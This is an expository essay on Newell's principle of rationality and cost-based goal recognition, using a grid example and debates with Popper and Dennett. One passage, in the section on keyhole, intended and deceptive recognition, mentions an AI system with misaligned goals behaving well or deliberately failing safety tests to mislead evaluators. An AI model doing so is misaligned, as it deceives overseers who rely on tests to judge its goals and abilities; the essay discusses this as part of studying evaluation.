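# The Principle of Rationality as a Modelling Assumption for AI Agents

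## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour

The principle of rationality is the assumption that an agent chooses its actions because they lead to its goals. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, stated it in the early 1980s. Researchers have since used it mostly in goal recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of airport security staff who watch a traveller cross the terminal and want to know whether she is heading for a particular boarding gate. A computer-controlled character in a strategy game faces a similar problem when it must guess where a rival is heading.

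People now face the problem of inferring goals from behaviour with AI systems that act on their own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that attributing a goal to such a system helps to explain and predict its behaviour, but that nobody has an established way of doing so reliably. A natural approach is to take a candidate goal and compare the system's actions with the best possible actions for that goal. The paper tests a language model that crosses a grid one cell at a time, and counts how many of its moves lie on a shortest path. The count is evidence about the model's goal only if an agent with that goal would tend to take short paths, and the principle of rationality supplies that assumption.

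### Actors, goals, plans and costs

Goal recognition involves two parties, which *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's 2021 survey of the field's assumptions, calls the actor and the observer. The observer is the person or system trying to infer the actor's goal. It starts with a list of candidate goals, one of which the actor is pursuing. It also has a model of the actor's world, which specifies where the actor begins, which actions the actor can take and what each action changes.

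An observer usually sees only some of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent performs actions a, b, c, d, e and a again. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) count this behaviour as a match for the observations b, d, a, because those actions occur in that order. It does not match b, d, c, because c came before d. The observer then infers either a shortlist of goals that fit the observations or a probability for each candidate goal.

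To calculate how probable each goal is, the observer needs a prior probability for it, which is how likely the goal is before the observer has seen anything. If nine in ten of the people who come through a certain door are going to the same gate, that gate should have a much higher prior than the others. Most published work sets the priors equal "for simplicity". Masters and Vered complain that this often leaves readers unable to tell whether a method can handle unequal priors, or whether the observer should revise the priors after every observation or keep them fixed.

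A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the actor from its starting point to a goal. Each action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. An optimal plan is one with the lowest possible cost, and there can be a great many of them. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

For example, an actor moves on a grid with nine columns, numbered 0 to 8 from left to right, and seven rows, numbered 0 to 6 from bottom to top. The grid has no obstacles. The actor starts at S, in column 4 of row 0, written (4,0). It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and each move has a penalty of 1. The two candidate goals are A at (0,6) and B at (8,6).

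```
row 6    A  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  B
row 5    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 0    .  .  .  .  S  .  .  .  .
column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

An optimal plan for reaching A takes the actor 10 moves, four left and six up. An optimal plan for reaching B also takes 10, four right and six up. The moves can be made in any order, so each goal has 210 optimal plans.

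This is also why goal recognition and plan recognition are different tasks, although many authors use the names interchangeably. An observer who knows the actor's whole plan also knows its goal, but one who knows only that the goal is A still has 210 optimal plans to choose from, not counting those that waste a move. The number of optimal plans grows quickly with the size of the grid. Masters and Sardina give an example of an 11-by-11 grid with 3,003 equally short routes to a single goal.

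### Stored plans and generated plans

Older systems used a plan library, a stored collection of the ways people or machines carry out tasks, which somebody usually had to write by hand. The observer matched the behaviour it saw against the entries. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives an example with four entries: hiking involves going to the woods; hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods; robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank; and cashing a cheque involves only going to a bank.

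The observer now learns that someone has got a gun. Strictly, nothing follows from this, because the library records that hunters get guns, not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every instance of getting a gun belongs to some activity on the list. Under this assumption, the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. Even if the person then goes to a bank, robbery doesn't follow, because a hunter might stop to cash a cheque on the way to the woods. To infer robbery, Kautz also has to assume that all the observed actions belong to one activity unless there is reason to think otherwise.

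Neither assumption concerns how the person chooses. The observer never has to consider whether robbing a bank is a sensible way to get money, or whether there was an easier route to the woods, because the library's author has already decided which behaviour counts as a way of achieving which goal. The method therefore works only if somebody can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal. Kautz accepted this limit, saying that the method was meant for stereotyped behaviour and would not cope with "truly unique and idiosyncratic behavior". Even on the small grid, a library for goal A would need 210 entries for the optimal plans alone, and its author would then have to decide which detours to include. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, a 2026 paper, adds that library methods typically lack a full account of what each action requires and what it changes, which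 limits where people can use them.

Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Their observer has only a model of the actor's world and a list of candidate goals, and it runs the planner to produce plans when it needs them. They describe plan recognition as planning in reverse, because the observer starts with actions and looks for a goal that would explain them. Masters and Vered credit two other groups, one of them working in cognitive science, with arriving at model-based recognition independently at around the same time. The model-based approach is more flexible than a library. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 follow-up, explains that a programmer can convert a library without loops into a model of this kind, but not the other way round.

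A model, however, generates too many plans. On the grid, an actor could walk to the right-hand edge, climb to row 6, pass through B, cross back and finish at A. This is a plan for A in the sense that it ends there. If the observer admits every sequence of moves that ends at the goal, then whatever the actor does is the start of some plan for A and also of some plan for B, so the observer learns nothing from watching. A library's author has already removed the silly plans by hand, but an observer that generates its own plans needs a rule for excluding them, and any such rule must be an assumption about how the actor chooses.

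In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner kept only the optimal plans, because an agent "should rationally avoid plans with higher cost than needed". In their example, an actor starts in room A of a building and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C. In *Goal-Intention Recognition*, a summary of a research programme on the subject, Sardina likewise explains that recognition can do without a plan library because the observer assumes that the actor behaves rationally.

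Some model-based methods do not compare costs. They may count landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include, or use a language model. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave several models a description of the domain, the candidate goals and a partial record of actions, and asked for a probability for each goal. Given a tenth of the actor's actions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the true goal among its top-rated candidates in 67% of problems, though it typically rated about five goals joint top. With the full record it reached 97%. The older GPT-4o scored about 44% with a tenth of the actions, 32% with three tenths and about 45% with the full record. The prompt contains no rule about how the actor chooses, so anything the models assume about this is implicit, whereas the assumption in cost-based recognition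 is explicit and people can inspect it.

### A first step to the left

Suppose the actor's first move on the grid is from (4,0) to (3,0). Almost anyone looking at the diagram would say that the actor is going to A, and the move counts support this. From (3,0), A is three moves left and six up, so the whole trip takes 10 moves including the first, which is the minimum. B is now five moves right and six up, for a total of 12. The first move begins 84 of the 210 optimal plans for A and none of the optimal plans for B.

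The actor can still reach B, but if B were its goal, it would be wasting two moves, one to go left and one to come back. Inferring that its goal is A therefore assumes that the actor prefers not to waste moves. An actor that did not care how long it walked might be just as likely to step left on its way to B as on its way to A, and the observer would then learn nothing about its goal from the step.

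A first move up, by contrast, leaves both goals 9 moves away. The actor could climb column 4 to the top row, using six of its ten moves, and still be on an optimal plan for either goal. Under this assumption, an observer can tell goals apart only by moves that are more wasteful for one goal than for another.

The observer also has to be right about what is wasteful. Suppose the floor is wet in the cells just above and just to the right of the start, and the actor assigns a cost of 5 to stepping onto either one. Its lowest-cost route to B now starts with a step left and goes around the wet cells, with a total cost of 12 rather than 14 through either one. A step left is then optimal for both goals. An observer that doesn't know about the wet floor will still conclude that the goal is A, and this inference is unjustified even though the actor is perfectly rational. Masters and Vered note that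 observers usually judge an actor by the observers' own costs, so an actor that behaves optimally under its own costs can look irrational.

The 2009 rule eliminates B after two wasted moves, even if B was by far the most probable goal beforehand. Later methods only lower B's probability, using a formula that gives behaviour a lower likelihood the more moves it wastes, so a strong enough prior can outweigh a single odd step.

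### Keyhole, intended and deceptive recognition

So far, the actor has walked as it would if nobody were watching. Researchers call this keyhole recognition, in which the actor is either unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the actor knows someone is watching and tries to make its goal clear. Kautz traces both terms to work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. Masters and Vered's survey includes a third situation, deceptive recognition, in which the actor tries to hide its goal or suggest a false one.

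Under keyhole recognition, the step left is evidence for A, for the reasons just given, but an actor heading for A might equally have started by going up. A cooperative actor would reveal its goal early. If it were heading for A, it would make its left moves first, because those separate A from B, and if it were heading for B, it would start by going right. So if the observer knows that the actor is trying to help, the step left is stronger evidence for A than it is under keyhole recognition, and a step up would be rather puzzling.

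Roboticists call this kind of helpful behaviour legible. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, define a legible plan as one whose observable actions lead the observer to assign the highest possible probability to the true goal. On several standard planning problems, they found that more legible plans were generally somewhat less efficient. The example grid is an exception, because going left first is no less efficient. Persiani and Hellström also argue that the robot needs a model of the observer's model of the robot, because an action is a clear signal only if it is clear to the observer, whose model may be inaccurate.

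A deceptive actor uses the same knowledge to mislead the observer. If it is going to B and wants the observer to watch A, it can step left first, even though this adds two moves. The step is rational if the actor also wants to mislead the observer. The observer still draws the wrong conclusion, because it compares the step with what an actor who wanted only to reach B would have done.

Masters and Vered stress that these three situations are assumptions the observer makes. The observer can be mistaken about which one it is in. Keyhole recognition is the default in the literature, and they call an observer naive if it always assumes it. The choice of default also matters outside navigation, when people evaluate AI systems. Arghal and colleagues cite the worry that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. An evaluator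 who treats such a test as keyhole recognition would take good behaviour as evidence of good goals and failure as evidence of inability, and could be wrong about both.

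## Newell's principle of rationality

Newell stated the principle while trying to explain what it means for a computer program to know something, and did not have goal recognition in mind. He gave his explanation at Stanford in August 1980, in his address as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *AI Magazine* printed the address in 1981 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

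*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) starts from the fact that engineers describe the same computer in several ways. A circuit designer talks about voltages and currents, a logic designer about bits, and a programmer about symbols and the operations on them. A programmer who knows the program and its input can usually work out what the machine will do without knowing any electronics. Newell called these descriptions levels and proposed a new one above the programmer's. At this knowledge level, an observer describes a system only by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do. People already talk about each other this way. Someone who says "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" is predicting what the man will do without needing a theory of how his memory works.

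### An agent without internal structure

At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with a body, knowledge and a set of goals. The body determines which actions the agent can take. A goal is also knowledge about a state of affairs in the world, but Newell separates it from other knowledge because the agent strives to bring that state about. For the actor on the nine-by-seven grid, the body allows four moves, the knowledge covers the map and the effect of each move, and the goal is to be at A.

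The agent has no further structure. Its knowledge has no maximum size, it never forgets anything, and it has no mechanism for storing or retrieving facts. Its body may be as complicated as a human being's, but that complexity lies outside the description. Newell designed the agent this way so that an observer could predict its behaviour without knowing its internal workings. At the lower levels, engineers get different behaviour by connecting components differently. Every knowledge-level agent has the same parts connected in the same way, so differences in behaviour must come from what the agents know, want and can physically do.

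### What "select" means

The principle of rationality is the law of behaviour at this level. If an agent "has knowledge that one of its actions will lead to one of ...", it "will select that action". The principle does not specify how the agent gets from the knowledge to the action. Newell compares it in this respect with Fermat's principle in optics, according to which light takes the path of least time, with no mechanism given. Fermat's principle involves a minimum, but Newell points out that his own "does not have built into it any notion of optimal or best".

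To "select" an action here means to admit it to a set of candidates, from which the agent's next action must come. The agent may not perform every action it selects. An observer can predict the action exactly if only one candidate remains, and otherwise can predict only that it will come from the set. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich includes this in the principle itself, saying that the agent selects the action "as one of the possible actions to perform next". Physical obstacles affect the set only if the agent knows about them, so someone who doesn't know that a door is locked will still select going through it.

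The exact wording also gives only a sufficient condition for an action to be a candidate, namely that the agent knows the action leads to a goal. Actions that lead to no goal could still be candidates. Inferring goals from behaviour requires the converse as well, that the agent does something only because it expects this to lead to one of its goals. Newell clearly intends the converse, since he also states the law more loosely as "Actions are selected to attain the agent's goals".

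### Several routes and several goals

The principle alone does not cover the case where several actions lead to the same goal. For this case, Newell adds an auxiliary principle, the equipotence of acceptable actions, under which the agent selects all of them. If each complete route across the grid counts as one action, an actor that wants to be at A selects all 210 shortest routes. It also selects the long route through B, because that route ends at A too and the goal requires nothing else.

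Neither of these two principles counts against a detour, so an observer who relies only on them learns nothing from a first step to the left.

Under a second auxiliary principle, the preference for joint goal satisfaction, an agent with two goals chooses from the actions selected for both. Cost enters Newell's account here. He mentions that an agent may have general goals, such as minimising effort or cost, which can narrow down a set of otherwise equally acceptable actions. If the actor wants to be at A and also wants to use as few moves as possible, only the 210 ten-move routes remain. If it must also collect a parcel from the bottom left-hand corner on the way, only one route remains, four moves left and then six up, and the observer can predict every step.

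The rule needs care when the extra goal is to minimise cost. Staying put costs least but does not get the actor to A, so "minimise cost" and "be at A" have no action in common. The extra goal has to be something like incurring no more cost than reaching A requires. To apply it, the observer has to compare the routes to A, which is more than intersecting two independent sets.

For Newell, efficiency is a goal that an agent may or may not have. A tourist who takes the scenic route to the museum obeys the principle of rationality just as well as a commuter who takes the direct one. Later researchers made the preference for efficient plans part of rationality itself, as Ramírez and Geffner did when they kept only the optimal plans. In Newell's terms, an observer who assumes this preference ascribes an extra goal to the agent, which the agent may not have.

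### Conflict and uncertainty

Sometimes no action serves both goals. Newell therefore adds preferences between goals, so that the agent wants one state of affairs more than another. The agent can have such a preference without knowing which state better serves some higher goal.

Uncertainty calls for a different extension, because the principle refers to actions that *will* lead to a goal, and an agent often knows only that an action might. Newell points to methods that decision theorists and game theorists had already developed. Suppose a traveller can walk to her gate in 10 minutes or take a shuttle that takes 6 minutes nine times out of ten and 30 minutes the tenth time. If she goes by expected value, she takes the shuttle, which averages 8.4 minutes. If she minimises her maximum loss, she walks, because the worst case is 10 minutes rather than 30. Both rules are reasonable extensions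 of the principle, so an observer who knows her goal and what she knows about the timetable still cannot predict her choice without knowing which rule she follows.

Newell denied that enough extensions would produce a principle that always determines the action: "No such principle exists." He knew that economists can always determine a choice with a utility function, which ranks every possible outcome numerically. He rejected this solution in a footnote because he thought it worked by assigning the agent a complete set of preferences that directly fixes what it does in every situation. The observer would then have a list of the agent's choices but would no longer be explaining them by its goals and its knowledge of the world.

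The footnote is convincing about a utility function fitted separately to each choice, but less so about a simple one. If each move on the grid reduces utility by 1 and reaching A adds 100, the observer still has to use the map to work out what the actor will do, so the actor's knowledge connects its goal to its actions.

### The lady or the tiger

Newell's example of an action that no extension could determine comes from Frank Stockton's short story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man into an arena with two identical doors. One hides a tiger and the other a beautiful woman, whom he will have to marry if he opens her door. The princess finds out what is behind each door and that the woman is her chief rival. She nods slightly towards one of the doors. Her lover opens it at once, and the story ends without revealing what was behind it.

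The lover is easy to predict. He wants to live and believes that the princess knows the secret and wants to save him, so he opens the door she indicates. But the princess wants him to live and also wants him not to marry her rival, and no door gives her both. An observer could know everything she knows and still be unable to predict which door she will indicate. Newell denied that this was a fault in the observer's model: "The dilemma belongs to the princess". Nothing guarantees that her goals are compatible, or that she has some higher principle for choosing between them. She does choose, but an observer may be unable to describe how in terms of her knowledge and goals.

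An observer who infers goals from behaviour is in a better position. Someone who saw her nod towards the tiger would have good evidence that jealousy was her stronger motive. Dietterich points out that an agent has settled any conflict between its goals by the time it acts, so the goals that an observer ascribes to explain the action never conflict. For the same reason, the observer can't tell from the nod how close she came to nodding the other way.

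Newell called this "radical incompleteness". He meant that whole ranges of behaviour may have no description at the knowledge level, and that only someone who knew how the agent processes information could account for them. *The Knowledge Level* (Basden, 2001), a critical review of Newell's theory, calls radical incompleteness a confusing concept. The confusion may come partly from Newell's use of the term for two different failures. In the case of the princess, the principle gives no prediction. In two other cases Newell mentions, it gives a definite prediction that is often wrong. It predicts that a person who has just looked up a telephone number will remember it, and that a person who has just learned some new mathematical axioms will know everything that follows from them. This second kind of failure comes from limits on memory and computation, and it is more dangerous for an observer,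 who has no warning that the prediction may be wrong.

Newell thought that the principle predicted much of everyday behaviour well. For example, it correctly predicts that people can find their way to their own bedrooms, and that those who know arithmetic can add up a column of figures.

### The observer and the agent

Newell then asked where an agent's knowledge is located. He drew a diagram of an agent and an observer who predicts what the agent will do. The observer can see the agent's surroundings and possible actions, and ascribes knowledge K and goals G to it. Both the agent and the observer contain a symbol system, Newell's term for stored symbols and the processes that work on them.

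| | Agent | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| At the knowledge level | Has knowledge K and goals G | Knows K and G, and knows that they are the agent's |
| Physically | A symbol system that works out what to do | A different symbol system that works out what an agent with K and G would do |

Newell defines knowledge, K, by its function, as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" that allows someone to compute the agent's behaviour by the principle of rationality. Neither party has a component that is K.

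Newell did not identify knowledge with a stored list of facts, because an agent can work out things it hasn't stored. A good chess player might be asked whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it can do so next move, or what changes if the bishop moves first or the rook is lost. There is no natural end to such questions, and the player can answer a great many of them without having stored the answers. An observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't say in advance which ones the player will be able to answer. In practice, the observer works out what the player could know by considering what the observer could find out from looking at the board.

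Newell thinks the observer makes predictions in the same way. The observer imagines having the agent's goals, looks at their shared surroundings, and works out what to do, without actually doing it. He needs no theory of the agent, only his own ability to solve problems. This is convenient, but he can easily carry over his own view of the situation, including his own idea of what is worth avoiding. The observer in the earlier example who did not know about the wet floor made this mistake.

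In the diagram, the observer already knows the agent's goals. Newell explains only briefly how the observer learns them. He says that goals are internal to the agent but fairly stable, so people can infer them from behaviour, and that human adults can sometimes say what they want. Goal recognition is an attempt to make that inference systematically.

### Is the principle circular?

Newell defines knowledge as whatever would make the agent's behaviour rational, and his principle is then that agents act rationally on their knowledge. This looks circular, because if an observer may ascribe any knowledge and goals that fit, it seems that any behaviour could count as rational.

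Dietterich illustrates the problem with an agent called Garfield, who opens a refrigerator and eats a plate of lasagne, a meat loaf and a carton of milk. The observer applies the principle in reverse, looking for knowledge and goals that would make this rational. Garfield may want to eat a lot and know that the refrigerator contains food. Or he may believe that the refrigerator is about to explode, and that he can prevent this only by eating everything in it. His behaviour is equally rational either way. Dietterich accepts that past behaviour will always agree with the principle if the observer chose the agent's knowledge and goals to explain that behaviour.

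The best reply is that the observer must choose an ascription and then use it to predict behaviour he has not yet seen. Suppose there is a plate of lasagne on the other side of the room. If Garfield wants food, he should walk over and eat it, but if he was only trying to prevent an explosion, he has no reason to. The two ascriptions fitted the first episode equally well, but they predict different behaviour in the second. A LessWrong essay, *grokking the intentional stance*, likewise suggests judging such a model by how well it generalises to new kinds of situation. It adds that a model that generalises well will probably need assumptions about how the agent works inside, which the knowledge level leaves out.

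Newell's examples of how programmers talk also have testable consequences. Suppose a programmer explains that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it doesn't know the rule on repeated positions. The explanation implies that giving the same program more computing time will not help. If the program does avoid the draw when given an extra hour, the programmer was wrong about what the program knew.

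The reply defends particular ascriptions against the charge of emptiness, but it is a weaker defence of the principle itself. If Garfield ignores the lasagne, the observer can keep the principle by deciding that Garfield is full or no longer likes lasagne. An observer who constantly has to make such revisions has good reason to doubt that Garfield is acting on goals at all, but no single failure forces that conclusion.

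Goal recognition leaves less room for repairs, because the observer fixes the candidate goals and the model of the world beforehand, but this is not enough to make the principle testable. On the grid, an actor could walk round the same four cells a hundred times and, under the equipotence principle, still be on its way to A. Its behaviour can count against both candidate goals only if the observer also assumes that the actor wants to avoid wasting moves. So in this setting, nearly all of the testable content comes from the preference for economy, which Newell deliberately left out of the principle.

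### Popper's rationality principle

The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended a similar principle for the social sciences. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), he argued that social scientists explain events by building a model of a typical situation, including the aims and knowledge of the people in it. A model of the solar system needs Newton's laws to make it move, but Popper thought a model of a social situation needs only the assumption that people act appropriately to their situation. He called this assumption "almost empty" because all the interesting content is in the model.

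Popper also thought the principle was false. His example is a flustered driver desperately trying to park where there is no space. Since people do not always act appropriately, the principle is not universally true, so it is neither a tautology nor knowable before experience. Popper nevertheless recommended that when an explanation fails, social scientists should blame the model and keep the principle. His main argument was that they learn more this way, because everybody already knows that people are sometimes irrational, whereas finding a mistake in the model may teach them something new. He also thought that the principle was close enough to the truth that it would rarely be the main cause of a serious failure, and that without it model-builders could make up whatever behaviour they liked.

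Popper applied the policy even to a madman, whose actions may be appropriate to the situation as he sees it, however mistaken his view. He also gives the milder example of a pedestrian who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, asks why the same treatment would not excuse the driver who tried to fit his car into a space that was too small. On his reading, the pedestrian responded sensibly to everything he could see, while the driver could see that his car would not fit. Lagueux admits that the line is hard to draw, since the driver may have been venting his frustration, in which case his manoeuvres served a purpose.

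Lagueux also finds a weakness in the argument from approximate truth. The principle holds for most people most of the time, but this statistical fact does not help with a particular driver who is an exception. The model of his situation may be entirely correct, and a social scientist who blames the model will be "correcting" something that was right.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of statement Popper's principle is. Notturno (2013), in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation*, reads it as a rule about what counts as an explanation. He holds that if we say somebody acted as he did because he is a madman, we admit that we have no explanation. This reading fits Popper's advice well, but it fits less well with his statement that the principle is part of testable theories, and it makes it hard to see what it would mean to call the principle "false". Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle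 Idealized*, treats the principle as an idealisation that can be useful in the social sciences but does not deserve the privileged place Popper gives it in every model.

Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, think that Newell's description of the principle "seems identical" to Popper's and that Newell probably had Popper in mind, although they find no citation. The influence is doubtful, because Newell traced his ideas to decision theory and to work by his colleague Herbert Simon going back to the 1940s. When the principle fails, Popper would look for a mistake in the description of the situation, whereas Newell would often look at how the agent processes information. Newell mentions that people process less under stress, which is a fair account of the flustered driver.

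Both suggestions are useful to an observer whose actor has just wasted two moves. Popper's is to check the map first, in case it omits a wet floor. The map is usually easier to check, but an observer who checks nothing else will keep wrongly assuming that the floor is wet when the actor is simply lost.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closest to Newell's view, as Newell acknowledged. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and Young and West quote his 1987 procedure for applying it. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will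 act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The recipe derives the agent's desires from what it *ought* to want, whereas Newell wrote of inferring goals from what the agent does. Goal recognition can use both, by basing the prior probabilities of goals on what the agent ought to want and updating them on its behaviour.

Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same part in both accounts. His main complaint was that Dennett left the levels "in the eye of the beholder", whereas Newell insisted that they "really exist, as much as anything exists". He argued that some descriptions apply to everything and others do not. Anyone can ignore an object's colour and consider only its mass, but an arbitrary tangle of electronics has no description as a logic circuit. Similarly, only some systems have a knowledge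 level, and whether a system has one is a fact about that system.

The exploding refrigerator is a problem for this argument. If observers may ascribe any beliefs at all, they can make almost anything look like a rational agent, and having a knowledge level is no longer special. To keep the class of systems with a knowledge level small, Newell needs to require that an ascription predict new behaviour. Basden objects that Newell asserted the reality of levels without justifying it, and that almost everyone who used the idea ignored the question. An exception is Kirsh's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Representation and Rationality* (1983), which considers the objection that different observers can interpret the same system differently, with no standard for deciding between them. Kirsh answers that the test of whether something is real is its "robustness", and that states of knowledge can in principle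 be as robust as any other states in science. Young and West defend Newell on pragmatist grounds, arguing that a general concept is real to the extent that it has practical effects, and that the knowledge level has them in the contexts where it predicts behaviour.

Newell's complaint fits Dennett's early writing better than his later work. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett says that one can decide on pragmatic grounds whether a computer is an intentional system, without asking whether it "really" has beliefs. But the later essay "True Believers", excerpted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, contrasts an ordinary person's prediction with that of a Martian who charts the physical paths of everything involved. When the ordinary prediction comes true, it looks like a miracle to anyone who doesn't think in terms of beliefs and desires.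 Dennett concludes that human affairs contain patterns that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance, and that we capture them by talking about rational agents. On this view, the observer chooses whether to look for the pattern but does not invent it.

Newell and Dennett are therefore closer than the phrase about the beholder suggests, and Newell's realism helps an observer less than it seems to. He held that the knowledge level is real, but his definition counts as knowledge *whatever* makes the behaviour computable, and two different ascriptions might do this equally well. When an actor climbs the middle column of the grid, A and B both fit, and its later moves will probably rule one out. If two ascriptions agree about every move the agent could make, Newell's definition gives the observer no reason to prefer either one.

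## Cost-sensitivity as a substitute for rationality

Planning researchers assume that every agent prefers lower-cost plans, a preference that Newell left optional. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner applied this assumption very strictly, accepting a goal only if the agent's behaviour fit an optimal plan for it. Their rule failed when an agent deviated even slightly from such a plan. In their 2010 example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six candidate goals, and its path fits no optimal plan for any of them. The 2009 rule therefore eliminates all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches.

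Their new assumption was that an agent with a given goal "is more likely to follow cheaper plans than more expensive ones". They called this "very reasonable" and went straight on to the next assumption. An observer who adopts it can rank the six goals throughout the walk. The top-ranked goals change along the way, and by the eleventh step only the true goal stands out.

A footnote in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) completed the change by making rationality "synonymous with cost-sensitivity". Psychologists had already moved in the same direction. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum) defines the principle of rationality as the assumption that agents pursue their goals "as efficiently as possible", given their beliefs, and credits Dennett among others. But efficiency is a stronger requirement than the one in the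 procedure of Dennett's that Young and West quote, where a rational agent only has to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Newell's principle only separates candidate actions from the rest, whereas cost-sensitivity ranks the candidates, so an observer can learn something from an agent's detour.

Newell's principle concerns actions that the agent *knows* will lead to its goal, but cost-based recognition also often fails to represent the agent's knowledge separately from the facts. Ramírez and Geffner assume that agent and observer both have complete information about the starting situation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, similarly assume that the agent's beliefs match the facts about its surroundings. For Newell, a man who takes the long way round because nobody has told him about a short cut is perfectly rational, but an observer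 who knows about the short cut and assumes that he does too will judge his route wasteful.

Cost-sensitivity also does not predict whether an agent will act at all. Suppose a man wants coffee, knows where to get it and has no other goals, but stays in his chair. He violates Newell's principle but not cost-sensitivity, which only compares plans for a goal the agent is already pursuing. Neither assumption implies the other, so cost-sensitivity is a substitute for Newell's principle rather than a more precise version of it.

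### Three meanings of "rational"

Masters and Vered include rationality in their list of confusing assumptions. Researchers usually say that the actor is rational in the sense of Russell and Norvig's textbook, meaning that it tries to maximise some performance measure. Some then use the word for a fully optimal actor, and others for one that is suboptimal but cost-sensitive, the usage Masters and Vered prefer. If an actor might be going to B, what an observer can conclude from its first step left depends on which meaning is used.

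| Meaning of "rational" | Routes the actor might take to B | Effect of a first step left |
|---|---|---|
| Fully optimal | Only the 210 ten-move routes | Rules B out |
| Suboptimal but cost-sensitive | Any route, but cheaper ones more often | Makes B less probable |
| Maximises a performance measure | Whichever scores best | Depends on the measure |

The last meaning is the broadest. If the measure is low cost, a successful maximiser is fully optimal. But a photographer who wants a picture from the left-hand side of the room may do best by starting left, even though she is going to B. An observer who knows only that she maximises something can't interpret her first step to the left.

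A single wasted move refutes Ramírez and Geffner's original assumption that an actor is fully optimal. Their softer assumption, cost-sensitivity, requires only that the actor prefer lower-cost plans. It fits real behaviour better but is much harder to refute, because a cost-sensitive actor may still take any route once. To test it, an observer would need to watch many trips to a known goal and check whether the shorter routes were more common.

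An observer who doesn't know the goal also has difficulty deciding what counts as irrational. Masters and Sardina imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water would be wasted effort for eggs or soup, but this is no sign of irrationality, since progress towards one goal is often wasted effort for the others. But she wastes effort whichever dish she is making if she heats the oven, or if she gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup.

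They define one sequence of observed actions as *strictly less rational* than another if, for every candidate goal, the lowest-cost plan that includes the first sequence costs more than the lowest-cost plan that includes the second. On the grid, an actor who steps up and then back down needs 12 moves in total to reach either A or B, while one who steps up and stays there needs 10. The observer can therefore judge the first actor's behaviour strictly less rational without knowing the goal. A step left is not strictly less rational, because reaching A still takes only 10 moves in total.

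The word "noise" is similarly confusing. Some researchers use it for mistaken observations, as when a faulty camera records a step that never happened. Ramírez and Geffner used it for wasteful steps that the agent did take. Masters and Vered recommend reserving it for mistaken observations, because otherwise people who have allowed for one problem may think they have allowed for both.

### What the observer has to assume

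To conclude from a step left that the actor is probably going to A, an observer relies on several premises:

- The actor's goal is on the list of candidates and does not change.
- The actor wants to save cost.
- The actor and the observer assign the same costs to the same actions.
- The actor is able to find cheap plans.
- The actor is not acting for the observer's eyes.

Each can fail while the others hold.

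Suppose a coffee machine is in the bottom left corner, at (0,0), and the observer has left it off the list. An actor heading there takes four steps left. All four also belong to an optimal plan for A, so the observer grows steadily more confident that the goal is A. None of the steps is wasted on the way to A, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the actor's efficiency.

The observer's method can also remove a goal from the list of candidates. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a security guard who sees somebody pause for a long time outside a locked conference room. The guard may well infer that the person wanted to go in, but a method that relies on a classical planner discards that goal at the outset because there is no plan for getting into the room.

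The assumption of cost-sensitivity fails for a woman walking her dog to B who wants the dog to get at least twelve moves of exercise. A first step left makes her trip exactly twelve moves long, but it leads the observer to infer that she is going to A. The step is misleading because she prefers a longer walk; if she were indifferent to length, it would only be uninformative. The observer can't easily fix this by giving her moves a negative cost, because Ramírez and Geffner's method, for one, requires costs of zero or more. It would instead have to change the goal to something like being at B after at least twelve moves.

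People may also want to save effort but be unable to see how. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to solve 23 puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Nine of the puzzles had no solution. People took about 15 steps on average before they recognised that a puzzle was impossible, and during those steps they were pursuing a goal that no plan could achieve, however much effort it took.

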